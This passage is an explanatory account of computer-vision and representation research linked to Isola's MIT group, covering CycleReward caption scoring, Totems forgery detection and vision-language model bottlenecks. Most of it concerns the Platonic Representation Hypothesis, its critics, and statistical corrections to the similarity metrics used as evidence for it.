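### Scoring a caption by rebuilding the picture

Chan later applied the same principle to text instead of drawings. *Cycle Consistency as Reward* (Bahng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to judge how well a caption describes a picture without asking people. One model writes the caption, an image generator draws a new picture from the caption alone, and a metric compares the new picture with the original. A fuller, more accurate caption should produce a closer match.

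DreamSim supplies this score. For the opposite task of judging a generated picture against its prompt, a model describes the picture in words, and a text metric called SBERT compares the description with the prompt.

In one example from Bahng and colleagues, eleven models described a snowy town square, and their captions scored between 0.51 and 0.64. The caption "a snowy street with people walking" scored 0.59 and ranked fourth, above several much longer descriptions. A single score is therefore noisy, because the generator can draw a good match from a vague caption or a poor one from a detailed caption.

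The team used the scores to rank the two items in each of 866,000 pairs, which were either two captions or two images. It then trained a smaller model, CycleReward, to predict which item in each pair had ranked higher. CycleReward needs only the image and the text, so it avoids the slow step of generating a new image every time.

On a test of detailed captions, CycleReward picked the better of two captions 60.5% of the time. Scoring each caption directly by regeneration reached 56.5%, and the best of three metrics trained on human preferences reached 54.3%. Ratings from three AI models determined which caption was better, so the test doesn't measure agreement with people. On five other sets of preferences that the team treated as human, CycleReward agreed with the labels about 65% of the time on average.

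The comparison with human preferences somewhat favours the method, because the three rival metrics were trained on short prompts for image generators rather than detailed captions. Bahng and colleagues ran a fairer test by taking the dataset behind one rival, ImageReward, replacing the human labels with regeneration scores and training the same kind of network. This version reached 50.0% on captions and 54.6% on generated images, compared with 50.7% and 56.7% for the version trained on human labels. Regeneration scores therefore did slightly worse than human labels on the same data, but they cost much less.

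CycleReward was weaker on generated images, scoring 55.5% against 64.1% for a much larger model that answers questions about pictures. Its strength on captions depended little on DreamSim in particular. A version trained only on caption pairs scored 58.0% with DreamSim, 57.9% with ordinary CLIP and 53.2% with LPIPS. Using an encoder instead of a patch-based metric mattered far more than tuning on human votes.

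The preferences were also useful for training other models. The vision-language model Qwen-VL-Chat's score on a captioning benchmark rose from 26.5 to 30.6 after training on the caption pairs, compared with 28.0 after training on preferences that OpenAI's GPT-4V had labelled.

### Chai: image synthesis and photographs that resist forgery

Researchers in image synthesis, Chai's doctoral subject, usually shrink training photographs to a single size, which loses fine detail. In *Any-Resolution Training for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2022), Chai and colleagues trained a generator on patches from photographs of many sizes, so it could learn detail from the largest ones. *Persistent Nature* (2023) extended Chai's work to three-dimensional landscapes. A virtual camera can fly through them without reaching an edge, and the scenery is unchanged when the camera returns.

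Better generators also make photographs harder to trust. *Totems* (2022), which Chai wrote with Jingwei Ma, Huh, Tongzhou Wang, Isola and others, proposes a physical defence. Before taking a photograph, someone places glass objects, called totems, in the scene. Each totem bends light, which adds a small, distorted view of the scene to the picture. A person who knows the totems' shape and material can trace the light back through them, reconstruct the scene and compare it with the rest of the photograph.

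A forger who erases a person from the picture would also have to alter every distorted view consistently, without knowing the exact properties of the glass. The method needs no training on examples of forgery, unlike detectors that learn to spot particular kinds of editing. But it protects only photographs of scenes where someone placed totems beforehand.

### Fu: visual information that models fail to use

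At Berkeley, Fu has continued to compare models with people. In 2024, Tyler Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, including Efros, published a test in which viewers identify which pictures show the same object from different angles. They collected 35,000 responses from more than 500 people on over 2,000 sets of images. People beat every vision model tested by a wide margin and spent longer on the harder sets.

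*Hidden in plain sight* (2025), by Fu, Bonnen, Devin Guillory and Trevor Darrell, found a different gap, between the answers vision-language models give and the information in their own visual encoders. These models join a visual encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. The team compared open-source models' answers with what it could read directly from their encoders, on tasks such as estimating depth and matching points between two pictures.

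The complete models did far worse than their own encoders, dropping to near chance. A researcher can find a matching point with the encoder by comparing its representations of the two pictures and taking the closest pair. The complete model has to make that comparison inside the language model and put the result into words.

Fu and her co-authors considered three explanations: the visual information might degrade as it passes through the model, the wording of the question might confuse the model, or the language model might fail to solve the task. The third was the main bottleneck. The visual information was still easy to read throughout the model, but the language model didn't use it effectively and carried over expectations from text. For instance, a model might judge which of two objects is nearer by what is usual for such objects, regardless of what the picture shows.

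Fu's newer work aims to reduce the computation that video requires. AutoGaze, from 2026, selects the patches needed to reconstruct a video within a chosen error and drops the rest before the main model processes the video. It cuts the visual data by a factor of 4 to 100 and makes the models up to 19 times faster.

### Fu on rules for AI data

Fu also co-wrote a policy paper, *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), with Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker, Darrell and others. They object to rules that apply only to "foundation" or "frontier" models, because the terms are vague and leave out the data. A fairly small model outside the usual definitions can match a large one if trained on a sufficiently specific dataset. They recommend considering the size and content of datasets, measuring what models can do, and avoiding hasty over-regulation.

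DreamSim is a harmless example of the effect, since about 16,000 training triplets were enough to change what several encoders did well. A regulator can fairly easily set a threshold for a model's size or computing power, but rules about a dataset's content are harder to enforce because judging it requires access to the data and some idea of which abilities it will produce.

### Sundaram: models that write their own practice problems

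In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (2026), Sundaram and five co-authors, not including Isola, turned from images to reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a language model learns almost nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. The team asked whether a model could write easier problems that would help it start learning.

They used two copies of the same model. The teacher writes practice problems, and the student trains on them. The teacher earns a reward only if the student then does better on a small set of real, hard problems, which the teacher never needs to see. Problems that merely look difficult or interesting therefore earn less reward.

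The experiments used mathematics problems that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts. The student learned to solve some of them by practicing on the teacher's problems. Rewarding the teacher for the student's measured progress worked more reliably than rewarding it for indirect signs of a good problem, which tended to make training unstable or the problems repetitive. The practice problems often came with wrong answers, but clear, well-formed questions mattered more to the student's progress than correct answers.

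## The convergence hypothesis and how it spread

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Minyoung Huh began meeting with Isola, Brian Cheung and Tongzhou Wang to discuss how making models larger affects their representations. About a year later, according to Quanta Magazine, they decided to write a paper on the evidence for convergence. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

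The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. The networks are the prisoners, and their training data, such as photographs and captions, are the shadows. Other researchers had already suggested that all strong networks might represent data in similar ways. Isola's team added the claim that networks converge toward a representation that reflects the statistics of the world rather than the quirks of a dataset.

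The team proposed three pressures toward convergence. Every extra task rules out some representations, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and the bias toward simple solutions that Huh had studied narrows the choice further. Networks trained on the same data could also converge by learning the same quirks, so agreement between a model of pictures and a model of text, which share no training data, is better evidence for the hypothesis.

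### Counting shared neighbours

Suppose a picture's two nearest neighbours are B and C in one model and B and D in another. The models share one neighbour out of two, so the score for that picture is 1/2. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all n inputs:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

Here N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the sets of input i's k nearest neighbours in the two models, and the bars denote the number of items in both sets. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers need captioned pictures. They check whether the pictures nearest to a given picture have the captions nearest to its caption.

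The team first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of the 19 classification tasks agreed more with one another, while weak models varied. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks, each trained on a different set of images, and many of those sets were synthetic. Some of the disagreement among weak models may therefore come from unusual training data.

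The main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with k = 10. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were trained in five ways: classifying labelled photographs, filling in hidden parts of pictures (MAE), learning from unlabelled images (DINOv2), matching pictures to captions (CLIP), and CLIP training followed by classification. For each pair of models, the team compared the layers of one with those of the other and kept the highest score.

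Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and better vision models also matched language models more closely. CLIP matched language models best, as expected of a model trained on captions. But the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, or 1.6 shared neighbours in ten. The paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

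The choice of score also mattered. The team had first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, and found only a very weak trend. They argued that the exact similarity between two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence was mainly about neighbours from the start, whereas the hypothesis makes a broader claim.

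### Why pictures and text might agree

The theoretical argument concerns an imagined world in which every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either. Two pictures then occur together as often as their captions do. If two events each make up 10% of observations, they would form 1% of nearby pairs by chance. If they form 4% instead, their pointwise mutual information is log 4, or about 1.39, whether one counts pictures or captions. The inner products of an ideal contrastive encoder equal this quantity plus a constant, so ideal encoders for pictures and captions would represent the same events as similar.

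The argument fails if captions lose information. Suppose black cats, white cats and bowls of milk each make up 10% of observations, and milk occurs with black cats in 4% of pairs and with white cats in 1%. In pictures, the pointwise mutual information with milk is 1.39 for black cats and 0 for white cats. If the caption for both is "a cat", cats make up 20% of captions and occur with milk in 5% of pairs, compared with 2% by chance. The pointwise mutual information is then log 2.5, or about 0.92, for every cat, and a model trained only on those captions can't recover the difference between black and white cats.

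The proof also covers only certain contrastive encoders. The language models in the Wikipedia test learned by predicting words, so the proof alone doesn't explain their scores, though the paper cites evidence that predictive models learn similar statistics.

A small study of colour gives the argument some support. The team counted how often colours occurred within four pixels of each other in photographs, then placed colours with higher pointwise mutual information closer together. The result roughly matched the arrangement of 20 colour words in language models, and both resembled human colour perception.

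### Efros's objection

Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the paper's four authors, thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, but that most data has features that are hard to translate, which is why people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

Isola and his co-authors had already conceded part of this. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* points out that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from an anonymous reviewer. The authors suggest a more cautious version of the hypothesis, in which the information two kinds of input share limits how similar their representations can become. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did produce higher similarity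 between language and vision models.

Isola tells critics who prefer to study differences that "the endeavor of science is to find the universals". He finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they may not. This is a good reason to study convergence, but it doesn't show how far convergence extends. Christopher Wolfram, a University of Chicago researcher who has compared language models, warned that a result from one dataset may not hold on a more unusual one. The cautious version of the hypothesis is a better answer to Efros than Isola's reply, because it allows for information that only one modality contains.

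Two philosophical papers object to the hypothesis's use of the word "reality". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of different modalities have similar structure but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated, because the events behind the data are not representations and so representations can't converge to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measuring what varies together can't determine what a representation is about. If a network responds the same way to horses and to cows seen at dusk, it might be mistaking the cows for horses, or it might represent "horse or cow at dusk". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and a high neighbour score does not solve it.

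### The group's follow-ups in 2025

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) asked in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* whether a prompt could make a text-only model's representations more like those of a vision or audio encoder. Sophie Wang was a member of the group, and Cheung was a collaborator.

They gave Qwen3 language models 1,024 captions of Wikipedia pictures and 975 captions of sound recordings. One prompt told the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, another to imagine hearing it, and a third gave no such cue. The model then wrote 128 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the team averaged its internal vectors over the text and all layers. They used the neighbour score to compare these averages with the vectors from DINOv2, trained only on images, and BEATs, trained only on sound.

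Writing a continuation raised the similarity to both encoders even without a cue. In the largest model, the cue to see raised the similarity to DINOv2 further and lowered the similarity to BEATs, and the cue to hear did the opposite. The cues didn't help when the model only read the caption.

One caption described Nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, the model described the rice, egg and toppings, and the caption's neighbours were other foods. The cue could also make a caption's neighbours match the vision encoder's less well. This happened when the model speculated about Dr. Seuss and Narnia in response to a caption about a map of "Suess", which showed part of Mars.

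Adding ten random visual words to each caption lowered the similarity, so visual vocabulary alone can't explain the gain, and the details had to suit the scene. The cue also helped a model answer 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, raising its accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14%, or about 55 more correct answers. Here a prompt drew out information that a text-only model already had, whereas Fu had found vision-language models that left visual information unused. But the measured representation includes text that the model has just written, so these scores are not directly comparable with the 2024 scores.

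The other follow-up, *Better Together* (2025), tested a practical prediction of the hypothesis. If pictures and text reflect the same world, text should help train a vision model even when it isn't paired with pictures. Isola, Sundaram and others trained a single network alternately on pictures and text. It used the same weights for both, so what it learned from text could change how it handled pictures.

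Unpaired text improved image classification, whether the image and text encoders had been trained separately or already aligned by earlier training. The team also used unpaired images and text to improve sound classification. These gains fit the hypothesis but don't require complete convergence, because one modality can help another even if they share only some structure.

### Wider models and chance similarity

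Citations from outside MIT show that the hypothesis spread there through the published paper rather than through former students. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell University, none of them from Isola's group, devised a way to translate one text model's representations into another's without paired examples. Quanta Magazine cited this kind of translation as a sign that similarity between models can be useful even when it is imperfect.

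In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how much of the reported convergence was due to chance. They found that a model's width and depth can both raise its scores. The three work at Swiss institutions and have no apparent tie to the group beyond using its paper.

Width is the number of entries in each representation. CKA compares two tables, one per model, that list the inner product of every pair of inputs' representations, including each input paired with itself. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so in each table, each input's inner product with itself is large and the others are relatively small. Two wide models can therefore produce similar tables even if they have nothing in common. For purely random vectors of width d and n inputs, the expected CKA score is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is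 about 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. Real representations are not purely random, so the amount of inflation will differ.

Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 32 layers each have 1,024. The more pairs there are, the higher the best score is likely to be by chance. In simulations with unrelated models, Gröger and colleagues found higher best scores with 128 layers than with 2.

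Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random partner. Any similarity that remains must be due to chance. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, find the best-matching pair of layers again, and repeat the process, using 200 shuffles in their simulations. They then sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one and take the 191st lowest as the threshold τ. With s for the real score, the corrected score is

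s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

If a pair of wide models has a CKA score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.55, the corrected score is only 0.11. A neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.03 becomes 0.13, so the result that looked weaker is slightly stronger after correction.

The neighbour score loses little because its chance level is low. If two models are unrelated, each of the k neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among the k neighbours in the other, so the expected fraction of shared neighbours is also k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this chance score is about 0.01, regardless of the models' width. The 0.16 reported in 2024 is about 16 times as high, although picking the best pair of layers raises the chance level somewhat.

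Gröger and colleagues then repeated the Wikipedia test with 204 pairs of models. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Most of the apparent global convergence therefore disappeared, while agreement on neighbours remained. Tests with video models gave the same pattern. The main evidence from 2024 holds up because Isola's team had chosen the neighbour score.

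Yet models in which the same items were neighbours still differed in how far apart those items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since two models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

### Relationships or distances

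In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues challenged this local reading in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. They work at the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH. Like the Swiss team, they have no apparent tie to the group and took up the question from published work. They point out that the neighbour score, unlike CKA, uses only nearby items and ignores exact distances. The Swiss comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

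They therefore built a global score that also ignores distances. For each model, they find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. If one model links A–B, B–C and C–D, and another links A–B, B–C and B–D, the score is 2/3. With randomly shuffled items, the expected score is 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 items.

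After the Swiss correction, similarity on this score still generally rose with model ability. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them. However, the tree also captures local structure, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. Some of the agreement on trees must therefore reflect the local agreement that was already known.

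To test distances, they gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that falls as the two models' distances diverge:

w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

D₁ and D₂ are the distances in the two models after rescaling, and τ here sets how much disagreement the test tolerates. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is about 0.91 at τ = 1 but only 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. As the team made the test stricter, similarity fell and its rise with model ability flattened out. At the strictest settings, modest and huge mismatches both get weights near zero, so these results rule out nearly identical distances but not rough agreement.

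### A doubt from within the group

Akarsh Kumar, one of Isola's PhD students, has questioned whether good performance implies good representations. In 2025, he published *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who are from outside the group. They compared small networks that draw the same picture. Some had evolved on Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose the images they found interesting, while others had learned to copy the finished images through ordinary training.

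In an evolved network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, similar changes tended to distort the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. Kumar and three coauthors describe the trained network's representation as fractured, meaning that it splits up things that belong together, and entangled, meaning that it mixes things that should be separate.

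If large models have the same flaw, two of them could agree on which inputs are alike while both organise the underlying concepts badly. A neighbour score wouldn't reveal this, because it compares how the models arrange inputs, not how they produce that arrangement. But each of these small networks generates only one image, so they are weak evidence about models that learn from billions of examples.
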